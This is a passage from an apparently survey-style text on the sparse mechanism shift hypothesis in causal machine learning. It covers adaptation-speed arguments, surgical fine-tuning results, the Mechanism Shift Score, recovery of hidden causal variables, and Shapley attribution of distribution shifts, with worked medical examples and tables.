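In the first row, the log-odds of disease rise by 2.2. By Bayes' rule, they rise by the same amount among patients who test positive and among those who test negative. The causal model needs this change once, but the anticausal model needs it twice, as well as a change to P(T). Le Priol and colleagues prove that, in general, when the cause of a variable with N values changes, δ is at least N times as large for the anticausal model as for the causal one.

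In the other rows, the effect's mechanism changes so that the effect no longer depends on the cause. The causal model has to change two parameters and the anticausal model three, so the causal model has the advantage on parameter count in both rows. But if the test is rarely positive after the shift, the causal model has to lower its detection rate from 90% to 5%. The anticausal model's positive rate starts at 27%, so it has less far to move. With these figures, the causal model is closer only if the useless test is positive for between about 45% and 98% of patients. Le Priol and colleagues prove that there is always a region of this kind, whose position and size depend on the original distribution.

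Counting the parameters that must change is also misleading when many of them change only slightly. Suppose P(Y|X) changes for only one value of X. With N = 20, the causal model has to relearn 19 parameters and the anticausal model 399. But most of the anticausal model's parameters change only slightly, so the two models have to move similar distances in parameter space. In simulations of this case, the causal model had little or no advantage.

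Le Priol and colleagues tested the theory on variables with 20 values, using 100 random distributions for each setting. They first drew the distributions as Bengio and colleagues had, with every possible distribution equally likely. The causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the anticausal model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it adapted faster on average across an equal mix of the two kinds of change.

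One can also infer the causal direction from data drawn in this way without any shift. The effect's distribution is an average over many values of the cause, which makes it more even than the cause's distribution. At N = 10, a rule that picks the variable with the more even distribution as the effect is wrong only about once in a thousand cases. When Le Priol and colleagues drew the distributions in a way that removes this clue, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. In the equal mix, the large errors from changes to the effect hid any difference between the models.

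Adaptation speed is therefore good evidence of causal direction if the shifts mostly act on causes, but unreliable if they often act directly on effects. A researcher who doesn't know the causal direction usually won't know which kind of shift the data contain. The next section describes methods that compare mechanisms between environments.

### Graphs with 10 and 20 variables

A shift in one mechanism leaves more of a causal model untouched when the model has more variables. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) used simulated graphs of 10 and 20 variables to compare six ways of training the same architecture, which has one small neural network per variable. The methods differed mainly in which other variables each network could use as inputs.

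- **No structure:** each network used all the other variables. One version had ordinary training, and the other had meta-learning, which trains a model on many shifts so that it adapts quickly to new ones.
- **Given structure:** each network used only the variable's parents, only its children, or both.
- **Learned structure:** the model had to find the parents from data that included interventions.

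Each test shift cut one variable off from its parents and drew its value at random. The models predicted each variable from the others, before and after training on a few examples from the new distribution.

The structured models adapted "considerably faster" than the unstructured ones, but the causal models adapted only "slightly faster" than the other structured models. Scherrer and colleagues plot these differences but give no summary numbers. The ranking suggests that much of the benefit comes from having fewer inputs, and less from having the causally correct ones. With few examples, the unstructured models overfitted even after one update.

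The updates fit the zero-gradient argument well. Training changed mainly the network for the variable that the shift had altered in the causal models, but it changed most of the networks in the unstructured models. Given enough data, updating every network in a causal model had almost the same effect as updating only that one. With few examples, limiting the updates helped, and Scherrer and colleagues did this by training each network more strongly the worse it fitted the new data.

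Before adaptation, the model that used both parents and children had the best average score. But it was very poor at predicting the parents of the altered variable, because that variable no longer carried information about them. The causal models avoided this failure, as the causal predictor did when the breathing test changed in the dust example.

Every shift in these simulations changed exactly one mechanism, and the researchers chose the variables. The results therefore show what a causal model gains if the SMS hypothesis holds in its strong form and the learner already has the right variables.

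### Modules in continual learning

The same reasoning applies to continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and has to keep what it learned earlier. Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) tried a small arithmetic example in *From IID to the Independent Mechanisms Assumption in Continual Learning*. The model receives two numbers and the name of an operation, and has to predict the result. After five tasks, "addition" changes to mean (x_1 + x_2)/5, while the other operations stay the same.

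Only a modular model, which learned to send each operation to one of several small networks, adapted to the change. A single network trained with elastic weight consolidation did well until then. This common method limits forgetting by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, so it also stopped the network from correcting how it computed addition.

This is an advantage of modules, but the experiment made the modules easy to find. The model received the name of the operation as an input, which marked where one mechanism ended and another began. It also had 20,000 training examples per task, so the experiment tested remembering more than learning from little data. Ostapenko and colleagues say there is still no clear method for learning modules that match true causal mechanisms.

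### Updating part of an ordinary network

Most neural networks have layers instead of a module for each mechanism. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether updating only part of such a network still helps. They took trained image classifiers, froze all but one block of layers, and retrained that block on a small labelled sample from a new distribution. The table gives the accuracy on new data for five of their nine shifts.

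| Shift | Best part to retrain | No retraining | Whole network | Best part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images | first block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| new subtypes of the same classes | a middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| every label swapped for another | last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| tissue images from other hospitals | embedding (first) layer | 86.2% | 92.3% | 95.6% |
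| satellite images from other years and regions | last three blocks | 35.5% | 38.9% | 44.9% |

On all nine shifts, retraining only the best part of the network beat retraining the whole network, and the best part depended on the type of shift. The gains were mostly a few percentage points. On corrupted images, the gains shrank with more new data, which suggests that freezing layers helps mainly by preventing overfitting.

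The benefit can be much larger without labels. Lee and colleagues adapted a classifier to a stream of corrupted images by making its predictions more confident and consistent. On the large ImageNet collection, updating every layer reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes many later methods that update a small part of a deployed network, often the layers that rescale its internal signals.

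Lee and colleagues analyse a two-layer network, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where B and v are the weights of the first and last layers and φ is a simple nonlinear function. If a shift multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, replacing B with BA⁻¹ cancels it exactly, but it may be impossible to correct the shift by changing v alone. If the shift multiplies every target by a constant, multiplying v by the same constant corrects it. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for some shifts and small samples, retraining the first layer alone reaches zero error while retraining both layers does not. When both layers are retrained, v adjusts to the few new examples and stops working for inputs missing from the sample.

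A similar pattern appears in robots. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They retrained each region of a model separately and measured how far that region's parameters moved. In all five models, changes in the appearance of a scene mostly affected the vision region, and changes in the wording of instructions mostly affected the language region. New objects affected both the vision region and the region that produces actions.

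Syed and colleagues then tested the method on a physical robot arm, using ten unlabelled observations to decide which regions to retrain. After a change in instructions, the arm succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 22 after full retraining, even though selective retraining updated only 0.04% as many parameters. In five scenes not used for retraining, it succeeded in 11 to 23 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 to 11 after full retraining.

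Retraining a small part of a network is not always enough to adapt it to a shift. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. For a shift to new shapes, retraining only the output layer and the layers that rescale signals, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training a new network from scratch. Freezing the original network and adding 5% more parameters gave an error of 0.0412, close to the 0.0387 from retraining everything. Much of what the original network had learned was still useful, but adapting it took more than adjusting its output and rescaling layers.

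### Adapting to 7,650 shifts in census data

The largest of these studies, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers Y|X shifts, which are the hardest for a fixed model. It uses American census data to predict whether people have a high income, whether they have recently moved house, and whether they have public health insurance. Training on one state or territory and testing on another gives 2,550 pairs for each task, or 7,650 in total. A language model turns each person's record into a list of numbers, and a small neural network makes the prediction from that list.

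Retraining the small network on 32 labelled people from the new state helped most where the Y|X shift was largest. For health insurance, retraining raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs, but by 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest shifts. Zeng and colleagues also compared retraining on the 32 people with using them to choose between models. Retraining was clearly better for insurance and moving house but only marginally better for income.

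They had expected methods that train fewer parameters to do better, since 32 examples are very few for a neural network. They compared full retraining with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small correction to each layer, and prefix tuning, which changes only a set of numbers that describes the state. The three methods mostly performed about equally well, except that prefix tuning was several points worse on health insurance.

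These results support the idea that a model can adapt from few examples even when P(Y|X) changes, but not that it must do so by changing few parameters. They fit Le Priol and colleagues' explanation better, because a network with many parameters can adapt quickly if each needs to change only a little. However, the study did not compare causal with non-causal models. It also did not test updating one mechanism at a time, because low-rank adaptation spreads its corrections over all the layers.

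### Are sparse updates evidence of causal modules?

Lee and colleagues connect their results to the ICM principle. They argue that a classifier has to reverse the process that produced an image from its label, so a change in one part of that process should require a change in only one part of the network. Their results are consistent with this, but they also have a simpler explanation. Early layers process pixels and late layers choose labels, so a change in the pixels is easiest to correct in early layers and a change in the labels is easiest to correct in late ones. The proofs for two-layer networks rely only on this order of processing, not on any assumption about causal mechanisms.

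Retraining one part of a network can also restore accuracy when the problem is in another part. Lee and colleagues added noise to one block of a trained network at a time, then retrained each block separately. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining any other single block gave no more than 69%. But when the noise was in the last layer, retraining the block before it gave 92.0% and retraining the last layer itself gave 91.8%, so comparing the results would not have identified the damaged part.

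Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, found the same problem in language models. They looked for the attention heads (small components that pass information between words) that one model used to judge whether Indonesian text was positive or negative, and selected about 63 of its 512. Disabling these cut accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, compared with 14% for the same number of heads chosen at random from the rest, so the selected heads were important to the task.

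Nur'aini and colleagues then adapted the model to four related languages, including Javanese, with 25 to 100 examples each. Retraining the selected heads worked well, but retraining random heads, or even the least relevant ones, sometimes worked just as well. They suggest that training can use spare capacity for a new task instead of changing the part that already performs it. Retraining the selected heads did, however, preserve the model's performance on Indonesian most consistently.

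Controls of this kind matter because many choices of layers can give similar results. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) tests all 35 ways to choose three of a network's seven groups of layers for a small correction. The results differed from no correction by only about 0.2 percentage points in either direction. If a method picks three groups and the result improves slightly, that is little evidence that the method chooses well unless its choice beats most of the other 34.

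Sparse updates need not be local. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) studies language models trained on a teacher model's corrections to their own text. Training changed relatively few weights, but these were spread across every layer and type of component. Counting the changed weights would make this look like a sparse mechanism shift, even though no single module accounts for it.

Sparse updates in a trained network are evidence about which layers can usefully change, not about whether the network contains causal modules. Syed and colleagues similarly describe parameter movement as a proxy for how much a region needs to adapt, not a measure of causal necessity. To show that a module represents a mechanism, researchers would have to change that mechanism alone and find that retraining the module works better than retraining other modules of the same size. They would also have to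 find that the module can stay fixed when other mechanisms change. Scherrer and colleagues' causal models come close to passing this test, but the team had assigned one network to each variable before training.

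## Can shifts reveal the causal mechanisms?

A model can reuse unchanged mechanisms only if someone knows what the mechanisms are, and in most problems nobody has a reliable causal graph. Data from several environments can help researchers find one. If few mechanisms differ between environments, the true graph usually explains the differences with fewer changed mechanisms than other candidate graphs. Some methods use this to choose between graphs, and others use it to recover causal variables that nobody has measured.

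### Why one dataset fits several graphs

In the earlier medical example, a disease D influences a test result T, which influences hospital admission A. Within one hospital, D and A are independent once we know T, and no other independences hold among the three variables. The reversed chain, D ← T ← A, implies the same pattern, as does the fork D ← T → A, in which the test result causes both the disease and the admission. Statisticians call graphs that imply the same conditional independences Markov equivalent. These three graphs can produce exactly the same joint distributions, so more records from the same hospital cannot show which one is correct.

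The direction of some arrows can be inferred from a single dataset. Suppose the disease and a faulty test kit K can each cause a positive result, so the graph is D → T ← K. Disease and faulty kits are independent overall, but among patients with positive results, learning that the kit was faulty makes the disease less likely. This kind of dependence arises wherever two unlinked causes have a common effect, which is called a v-structure. Perry and colleagues give the general rule that two graphs are Markov equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. If three variables are all linked to one another, there can be no v-structures, so all six possible graphs are equivalent.

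Learning a causal graph from independences also requires faithfulness, the assumption introduced earlier that no independence is a numerical coincidence. The thermostat example violates this assumption, so an algorithm that relies on it would wrongly infer that outdoor and indoor temperature do not affect each other.

### The Mechanism Shift Score

Adaptation speed is an indirect sign of causal direction, but researchers can also compare the conditional distributions directly. If X causes Y and only one of the two mechanisms changes, both factors in the reverse direction generally change, as shown earlier. An observer who finds one changed factor in one direction and two in the other can therefore infer that the direction with one change is causal. If both mechanisms change, each direction has two changed factors, and the observer cannot tell which is causal.

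Perry and colleagues extend this idea to larger graphs with their Mechanism Shift Score. For a candidate graph G, the score takes every pair of environments and counts the conditional distributions that differ:

MSS(G) = Σ_(e, e′) Σ_j 1[P^e(X_j | parents of X_j in G) ≠ P^e′(X_j | parents of X_j in G)].

The term 1[…] is 1 if the two distributions differ and 0 otherwise. The method chooses the Markov equivalent graph with the lowest score.

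The earlier medical table can illustrate the calculation. Its four columns describe the original hospital, one where the disease has spread, one with a better test and one with fewer beds. If we treat each column as an environment, there are six pairs of environments.

| Candidate graph | Factors | Pairs in which each factor differs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D → T → A (true) | P(D), P(T\|D), P(A\|T) | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |
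| D ← T → A | P(T), P(D\|T), P(A\|T) | 5, 5, 3 | 13 |
| D ← T ← A | P(A), P(T\|A), P(D\|T) | 6, 6, 5 | 17 |

The hospitals have to be compared in pairs. Every factor in the table changes somewhere among the four hospitals, so counting the factors that ever change would give three for each graph. Any two hospitals differ in only one or two mechanisms, and these differences distinguish the graphs. If all three mechanisms differed between every two hospitals, each graph would score 18.

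With exact distributions, the true graph can never score higher than any other graph. If the mechanism of X_j differs between two environments, then under faithfulness the distribution of X_j differs whichever other variables we condition on, because the environment acts on X_j directly. Every change that adds a point to the true graph's score therefore also adds a point to every other graph's score.

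A wrong graph can also gain extra points. In the fork, for example, the test result is a cause of the disease. Moving to the better test leaves P(D) at 10%, so the true graph gets no point for D. The fork does get one, because P(D|T) depends on how the test works and so changes with the test.

### How many environments does the method need?

Perry and colleagues derive a guarantee from this argument. A wrong graph in the equivalence class reverses at least one arrow, so for some variable X_j it either omits a true parent Z or treats a true effect Z as a parent. If the mechanism of Z differs between two environments and the mechanism of X_j does not, the wrong graph gets a point that the true graph does not.

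Suppose that each mechanism differs between two environments with probability ρ, independently of the others. The tie then breaks in a given pair with probability at least ρ(1 − ρ). We can divide n environments into ⌊n/2⌋ separate pairs, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down, and the tie survives only if none of these pairs breaks it. If the class contains K graphs, adding up the risks gives

P(the true graph alone has the lowest score) ≥ 1 − K[1 − ρ(1 − ρ)]^⌊n/2⌋.

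For three fully connected variables, K = 6. At ρ = 0.5, the term in square brackets is 0.75. The risk is at most 6 × 0.75¹⁶ = 6.0% with sixteen pairs of environments and 4.5% with seventeen, so 34 environments are enough for 95% certainty.

| Probability that a mechanism differs between two environments | Environments for 95% certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 102 |
| 0.99 | 964 |

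When shifts are rare, most pairs of environments are identical and provide no information. When shifts are very common, a mechanism seldom stays fixed while its neighbour changes. The bound is symmetric between the two cases, so extremely sparse shifts are no more useful for finding the graph than correspondingly dense ones.

These figures are conservative in that the proof uses only 17 of the 561 pairs that 34 environments form. But they also rest on the optimistic assumption that we know every distribution exactly. With real samples, a researcher must test whether two conditional distributions differ, and each test can be wrong.

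### Simulations and protein data

Perry and colleagues first simulated the ideal case, in which a method knows exactly which distributions differ. They used random graphs of six variables, with five environments, and changed half of the mechanisms in each environment. As they added environments, their score eventually identified every arrow. A method that pooled all the data ended up identifying no more arrows than it could have from a single environment. The advantage of comparing pairs shrank when shifts were extremely rare or extremely common, consistent with the bound.

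The next simulations used three environments with 500 samples each. A statistical test designed for linear relations did noticeably worse than flexible ones because the simulated relations were curved. A kernel test, which can detect many kinds of dependence, did best. It directed more arrows than the pooled method, but more of them were wrong when each environment had few samples.

A weak test can even help identify the causal direction. In a two-variable simulation where the size of the noise depended on the cause, the tests could not detect changes in P(Y|X). When both mechanisms changed, the method detected only the change in P(X) and so still found the right direction, although in theory the direction is undecidable when both change. This success is fragile, because with more data the tests would presumably detect both changes and the method could no longer choose a direction.

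Perry and colleagues tested their method on the human immune cell data described earlier, which are real measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules. The data came from nine experimental conditions, with about 700 to 900 cells in each. The researchers gave the method the 17 links in a published graph of these molecules, without the arrows, and used it to find the directions.

One graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows matched the published ones. It included the well-known arrow from Mek to Erk, which three other teams' methods had missed. The arrows that did not match were:

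- **PIP2 → PIP3:** biologists believe that each of these two molecules affects the other, so a graph without loops cannot represent them correctly.
- **Mek → Raf:** the published graph has the opposite arrow, but many other methods also find this one.
- **The links among PKA, PKC and P38:** other methods disagree about some of these directions, but they agree that the arrow from P38 to PKA, which the lowest-scoring graph contains, is wrong.

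The result is encouraging but does not show that shifts in these cells are sparse. Even in the best graph, an average of 8.9 of the 11 mechanisms differed between two conditions, which satisfies the weak form of the SMS hypothesis but not the strong form. At this rate, ρ in the bound is 0.81, and the nine environments give four separate pairs, so the guaranteed probability of finding the right graph is zero even with only two candidates. The method appears to have done better than its guarantee, though the published graph used to judge it is itself in doubt. Perry and colleagues note that violated assumptions, such as feedback loops, may have raised the number of apparent shifts.

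### Pooled data and dense shifts

The pooled method in these comparisons is the first stage of a method that Biwei Huang and colleagues published in 2020. As Perry and colleagues describe it, the pooled method adds the environment to the data as an extra variable E and looks for independences in the combined dataset. It uses the PC algorithm, which removes the link between two variables if they are independent given some of the others, then directs as many of the remaining links as it can.

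The environment variable (E) helps because no other variable in the data can cause it. Suppose that only the frequency of the disease (D) differs between hospitals. In the true graph, E → D → T, the environment and the test result (T) are independent once we know whether a patient has the disease. If T caused D instead, the graph would be E → D ← T, and the environment and the test result would be independent when we don't know whether the patient has the disease. We can therefore tell from the data which way the arrow points. If E acts on both D and T, all three variables are linked, so no independence remains and the algorithm cannot direct the arrow between D and T.

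Adding environments can therefore make this stage less useful. With enough hospitals, every mechanism will change somewhere, even if any two hospitals differ in only one. Huang and colleagues' second stage deals with the remaining links by measuring how strongly changes in one factor depend on changes in another. Under the information reading of the ICM principle, this dependence should be weaker in the causal direction.

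Dense shifts can thus still reveal the causal direction if the mechanisms vary independently. For a pair of variables, the causal de Finetti theorem covers environments in which the cause's distribution and the effect's mechanism both vary. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* proves that, under faithfulness, variation in only one of them is also enough to identify the direction.

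If we know the distributions exactly, we can find the causal direction between two variables by counting mechanism changes between just two environments, provided they differ in one mechanism. Checking whether two mechanisms change independently takes many environments, because independence is a pattern across environments. If most mechanisms change at once and their changes are dependent, as when people respond to a new policy, neither method works reliably.

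Pair-by-pair comparison and pooling both allow hidden common causes only if those causes are constant within each environment. A hospital's admission policy meets this condition because it is the same for all the hospital's patients. But smoking varies between patients in the same hospital, so if it affects both the disease and admission and nobody records it, both methods can give wrong answers.

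### Finding changed mechanisms without the whole graph

Researchers often want to know only which mechanisms differ between groups, such as the cells of healthy people and those of people with cancer. Estimating a full graph for each group and comparing them does more work than needed, and errors in either graph can look like shifts. *Identifying Causal Mechanism Shifts Under Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* (Xia, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the changes directly.

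The method assumes that each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise:

X_i = f_i(parents of X_i) + N_i.

It starts with a variable X_l that has no effects among the recorded variables. Only one factor of the joint distribution contains X_l, so

log p(x) = log p(all other variables) + log p_N(x_l − f_l(parents of X_l)).

If we change x_l slightly, only the last term changes, and it depends only on the noise. For a variable without effects, we can therefore predict the slope of log p(x) in the direction of that variable exactly from the noise value. This slope is one component of the score function, an unrelated use of the word "score".

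Xia and colleagues apply the same check to data pooled from all the environments. If X_l has the same mechanism everywhere, the noise still determines the slope. If f_l differs between environments, the noise no longer determines the slope, because the other variables carry information about which environment a case came from and therefore which function applies. The algorithm records whether X_l has shifted, removes it, and repeats the check on another variable that affects none of those left.

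In simulations with six kinds of noise, the method consistently outperformed five others on the F1 score, which penalises both missed shifts and false alarms. Xia and colleagues also applied it to gene activity in ovarian cancer patients at different stages of the disease.

Their theorem doesn't require the sparse shifts that Perry and colleagues rely on, because it uses the assumption about noise instead. That assumption doesn't hold if the noise is larger for some values of the parents than for others. The slope then depends on more than the noise, and the check can fail even when nothing has shifted. The theorem also excludes shifts that leave the function f_l unchanged, such as a change in the spread of the noise alone. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of samples, so twice as much data takes about eight times as long.

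### Recovering variables that nobody has measured

All these methods need data on the causal variables themselves. But a camera records pixels rather than the positions of objects, and biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes when they may be interested in a few underlying processes. In such cases, the learner must recover the hidden variables as well as the relations between them.

Hidden variables cannot be identified from observations without further assumptions. Suppose a video depends on two hidden variables: the position of a ball, Z_1, and the brightness of a lamp, Z_2. A model could describe the same video equally well with the sum U = Z_1 + Z_2 and the difference V = Z_1 − Z_2. A single set of images may contain nothing that distinguishes the original pair from this one.

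*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) shows how sparse changes can settle the question. Suppose one action moves the ball by one unit and another brightens the lamp by one unit. Each action affects only one of Z_1 and Z_2, so a graph with these variables needs two arrows from actions to variables. Each action affects both U and V, so a graph with those variables needs four. A learner that fits the data with as few arrows as possible will choose Z_1 and Z_2, the ball and the lamp.

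Their theorem covers a sequence of observations in which hidden variables may depend on earlier hidden variables and on earlier actions. An "action" can also be the label of an environment with unknown interventions, which connects the theorem to the SMS hypothesis. It rests on four main conditions:

- **Nothing is lost:** apart from measurement noise, different hidden states always produce different observations, and the relation between them is smooth.
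- **The effects vary enough:** the hidden variables respond to actions and to their own past in sufficiently different ways.
- **The learned graph is sparse:** it has no more arrows than the true graph.
- **The graph distinguishes the variables:** each hidden variable is the only one that certain sets of causes or effects have in common.

Under the first two conditions, a model that fits the data perfectly recovers the hidden variables up to a linear mixture. The other two conditions remove the mixing. If the hidden variables follow normal distributions with fixed variances, the learner recovers each one separately, but not its label, unit or zero point. For example, it might list the lamp before the ball and measure the ball's position from the other side of the room.

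The last condition allows an action to affect more than one variable. Suppose there are three hidden variables, and the first action affects variables 1 and 2, the second affects 1 and 3, and the third affects 2 and 3. Variable 1 is then the only one that the first two actions both affect, and the other pairs of actions identify variables 2 and 3 in the same way. The theorem also holds without actions if every variable influences its own next value and no two variables influence each other.

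If shifts are dense, a learner that minimises the number of arrows can recover the wrong variables. Suppose one action moves the ball and brightens the lamp by one unit each, and another moves the ball and dims the lamp by one unit each. The first action changes only U, and the second changes only V. The learner would therefore choose the two mixtures, and it would fit the data perfectly despite the mistake. The fourth condition excludes this example because both actions affect the same two variables, but a researcher who cannot see the hidden variables cannot check the condition directly.

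Lachapelle and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which a random neural network turned ten hidden variables into 20 observed ones. Most rival methods recovered the hidden variables only as linear mixtures. With a suitable penalty on the number of arrows, their method separated the variables much better, but without the penalty it did about as well as its rivals. The penalty also helped, though less, in most simulations that broke one of the theorem's conditions. These tests support the theory but do not show whether changes in real images or cells are sparse enough for it to apply.

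### Has the hidden variable changed, or the measurement?

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* treats recovering hidden variables and discovering causal graphs as versions of one problem. In both, the learner has data from environments with different distributions, and that variation makes the variables or the graph identifiable.

Researchers usually assume that the distributions of hidden variables vary while the process that turns those variables into observations stays fixed. The paper proves that one well-known method can work equally well when the distributions stay fixed and the process varies. In its brain-imaging example, researchers could either scan patients with different conditions or measure one patient with several diagnostic techniques.

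The proof uses the fact that the two situations can produce identical data. For example, if a hidden variable had twice the spread in one environment, the observations would be the same as if the variable were unchanged and the instrument doubled its reading. Choosing between these explanations requires information from outside the data. Counting changes doesn't help, because each explanation involves one change.

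The paper also shows that, under suitable conditions, the same d + 1 environments are enough to recover both d hidden causal variables and the separate noise term that affects each of them. Solving the two problems separately would take 2d + 1 environments. Each variable is still recoverable only up to a change of scale, which may be nonlinear.

Even d + 1 environments can be hard to obtain. In *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024), Chen, Bello and colleagues prove that two can be enough if the aim is only to find which hidden mechanisms differ. They illustrate the problem with a 50-question personality test taken by people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, whose answers depend on five hidden traits.

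Their method requires the observations to be linear mixtures of the hidden variables, and the relations among those variables to be linear too. Each noise term can then be written as a weighted sum of the observations:

ε_i = m_i1 X_1 + m_i2 X_2 + … + m_ip X_p.

The weights for ε_i depend on the mechanism of hidden variable i and on the measurement process, which must be the same in every environment. If the weights differ between two countries by more than a change of sign, the mechanism of variable i has changed. The method matches noise terms across countries by the shapes of their distributions, so each term must have a distinct shape that stays the same across countries, and at most one may be normal. Under these conditions, the method works however many mechanisms change, even if causal arrows reverse. But it does not recover the hidden traits, so a researcher learns that a particular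 mechanism has changed without learning exactly what its variable is.

### Hidden values in survey data

Garg and colleagues made one of the first attempts to recover hidden causal variables and their graph from real surveys. They assume that each answer depends on the hidden variables in the same way in every country, and they use the sparse prior described earlier to infer which mechanisms differ.

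They first tested the model on simulated data with three hidden variables and 12 environments. The table compares the full model with two versions that drop part of the sparsity assumption. The fit is the average log-probability that a model gives to an observation, so higher is better. The measurement error is the average error in the estimated links between hidden variables and answers, and it also penalises a wrong causal order.

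| Version | Fit | Error in identifying shifts | Measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| full model | −13.3 | 26% | 8.45 |
| no minimum size for a shift | −12.0 | 55% | 10.51 |
| every mechanism may change everywhere | −10.5 | not applicable | 10.89 |

The versions with weaker assumptions fit the data better but recovered the true structure less well, so a researcher who chose the best-fitting model would get the worst one for causal purposes.

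The full model had an error of 26% in detecting shifts. Nine of the 36 possible shifts were real, so a model that detected no shifts would have had an error of 25%. The sparse prior prevented many false positives, but this result gives little reason to trust the full model to identify which mechanisms changed in a given environment.

Garg and colleagues then used a language model to write survey answers for 11 environments, with 1,000 respondents in each. Ten environments each shifted one of five political opinions, such as views on trade or immigration, and the eleventh was a baseline. The method recovered recognisable versions of all five opinions and a causal order consistent with the known effects. It did not isolate party loyalty, which it spread over several hidden variables. Because the team designed the shifts to be sparse, the experiment tests the method under favourable conditions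 but does not test the SMS hypothesis.

In their largest application, they analysed 85,851 people's answers to 37 questions from the World Values Survey, treating each country as an environment. The three hidden variables corresponded to economic hardship, demographics (age and marital status) and cultural conservatism. Two of them resemble the axes of a map of world cultures that political scientists have long used. In the estimated graph, hardship and demographics both substantially affected conservatism, while hardship had almost no effect on demographics.

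The evidence for the hidden variables is stronger than the evidence for their causal order. Garg and colleagues found the same variables when they removed the sparsity assumption, but they acknowledge that the causal order would then be arbitrary. The shifts they inferred between countries were only mildly sparse, although many were small. The conclusion that hardship makes people more conservative, and not the reverse, therefore depends on an assumption that these data support only weakly.

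## Are real shifts sparse?

The real data discussed so far, from immune cells and the World Values Survey, give the SMS hypothesis only weak support. But counting changed mechanisms treats a tiny change the same as a huge one, so measuring how much each mechanism contributes to a shift is more informative.

### Attributing a shift to its mechanisms

In *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues replace the mechanisms of the old environment one at a time with those of the new one. After each replacement, they recalculate the quantity they want to explain, such as the average of one variable, and attribute the change to the mechanism they just replaced.

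The credit depends on the order in which the mechanisms are replaced. In the earlier medical example, suppose the disease spreads and the laboratory also adopts the better test, which gives fewer false positives. The table shows the share of positive results for each combination.

| | Old test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| **10% have the disease** | 27.0% | 13.5% |
| **50% have the disease** | 55.0% | 47.5% |

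Replacing the disease's mechanism first adds 28 points, and replacing the test's mechanism then removes 7.5. In the reverse order, the test removes 13.5 points and the disease then adds 34. The better test removes fewer points after the disease has spread because fewer healthy people remain who could get a false positive.

Budhathoki and colleagues average each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders, so they do not have to choose one. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the disease contributes (28 + 34)/2 = 31 points and the test contributes −(7.5 + 13.5)/2 = −10.5 points, which add up to the actual rise of 20.5 points. An exact calculation for n mechanisms involves up to 2ⁿ combinations, more than a million for 20 mechanisms, so large systems need approximations.

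A change in the whole joint distribution is easier to divide up. If we measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the contributions simply add:

D(new joint ‖ old joint) = Σ_j D(new mechanism j ‖ old mechanism j).

In the example, the disease contributes 0.51 and the test 0.05. The formula averages each mechanism's change over the new distribution of its parents, so these figures depend on that distribution as well as on how far each mechanism moved. If the disease had not spread, the same new test would have contributed 0.08, because more patients would have been healthy.

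Budhathoki and colleagues applied the Shapley method to American census records from 1994, treating men and women as two environments. They wanted to explain why a larger share of men earned more than $50,000 a year. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. Nearly all of the gap they attributed came from the mechanism for occupation given education. The mechanisms for education and for income given education and occupation contributed almost nothing.

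This looks like a sparse shift, but the variables are coarse. The records give people's level of education but not their subject, and Budhathoki and colleagues point out that men and women tend to study different subjects. If the records included subject, some of the difference might move from the mechanism for occupation to the one for education. Their procedure also favours sparse answers, because it can assign exactly zero contribution to any mechanism whose change is not statistically significant.

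### What attribution takes for granted

The method requires a known causal graph that is the same in both environments and has no hidden common causes. It also assumes that each mechanism can change without the others, which is the influence reading of the ICM principle. The answer depends heavily on the graph. If we wrongly believed that the test result caused the disease, the share of positive results would be its own mechanism. With the same data, we would then attribute the whole rise of 20.5 points to the test.

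Estimation also adds error. In simulations with a known graph, Budhathoki and colleagues closely recovered the true contributions when they fitted linear relations with linear regression. With boosted decision trees, a more flexible method, the errors were larger and grew with the size of the shift.

Researchers who don't know the graph can try to learn it first. Song, Mueller and Manatakis (2026), in *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions*, did this for 36 genes in melanoma cells. They compared ordinary cells with cells that had a single gene knocked out, so the true cause of each shift was known and sparse. Their method ranked the correct gene first in all three cases they tried.

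But changing that gene alone in the fitted model reproduced only 75%, 57% and 28% of the measured difference. In the third case, the best result changed four genes and still reproduced only 66%. An analyst who didn't know about the knockout might have concluded that several mechanisms had changed. Errors in a learned graph can therefore make a sparse shift look denser than it is.

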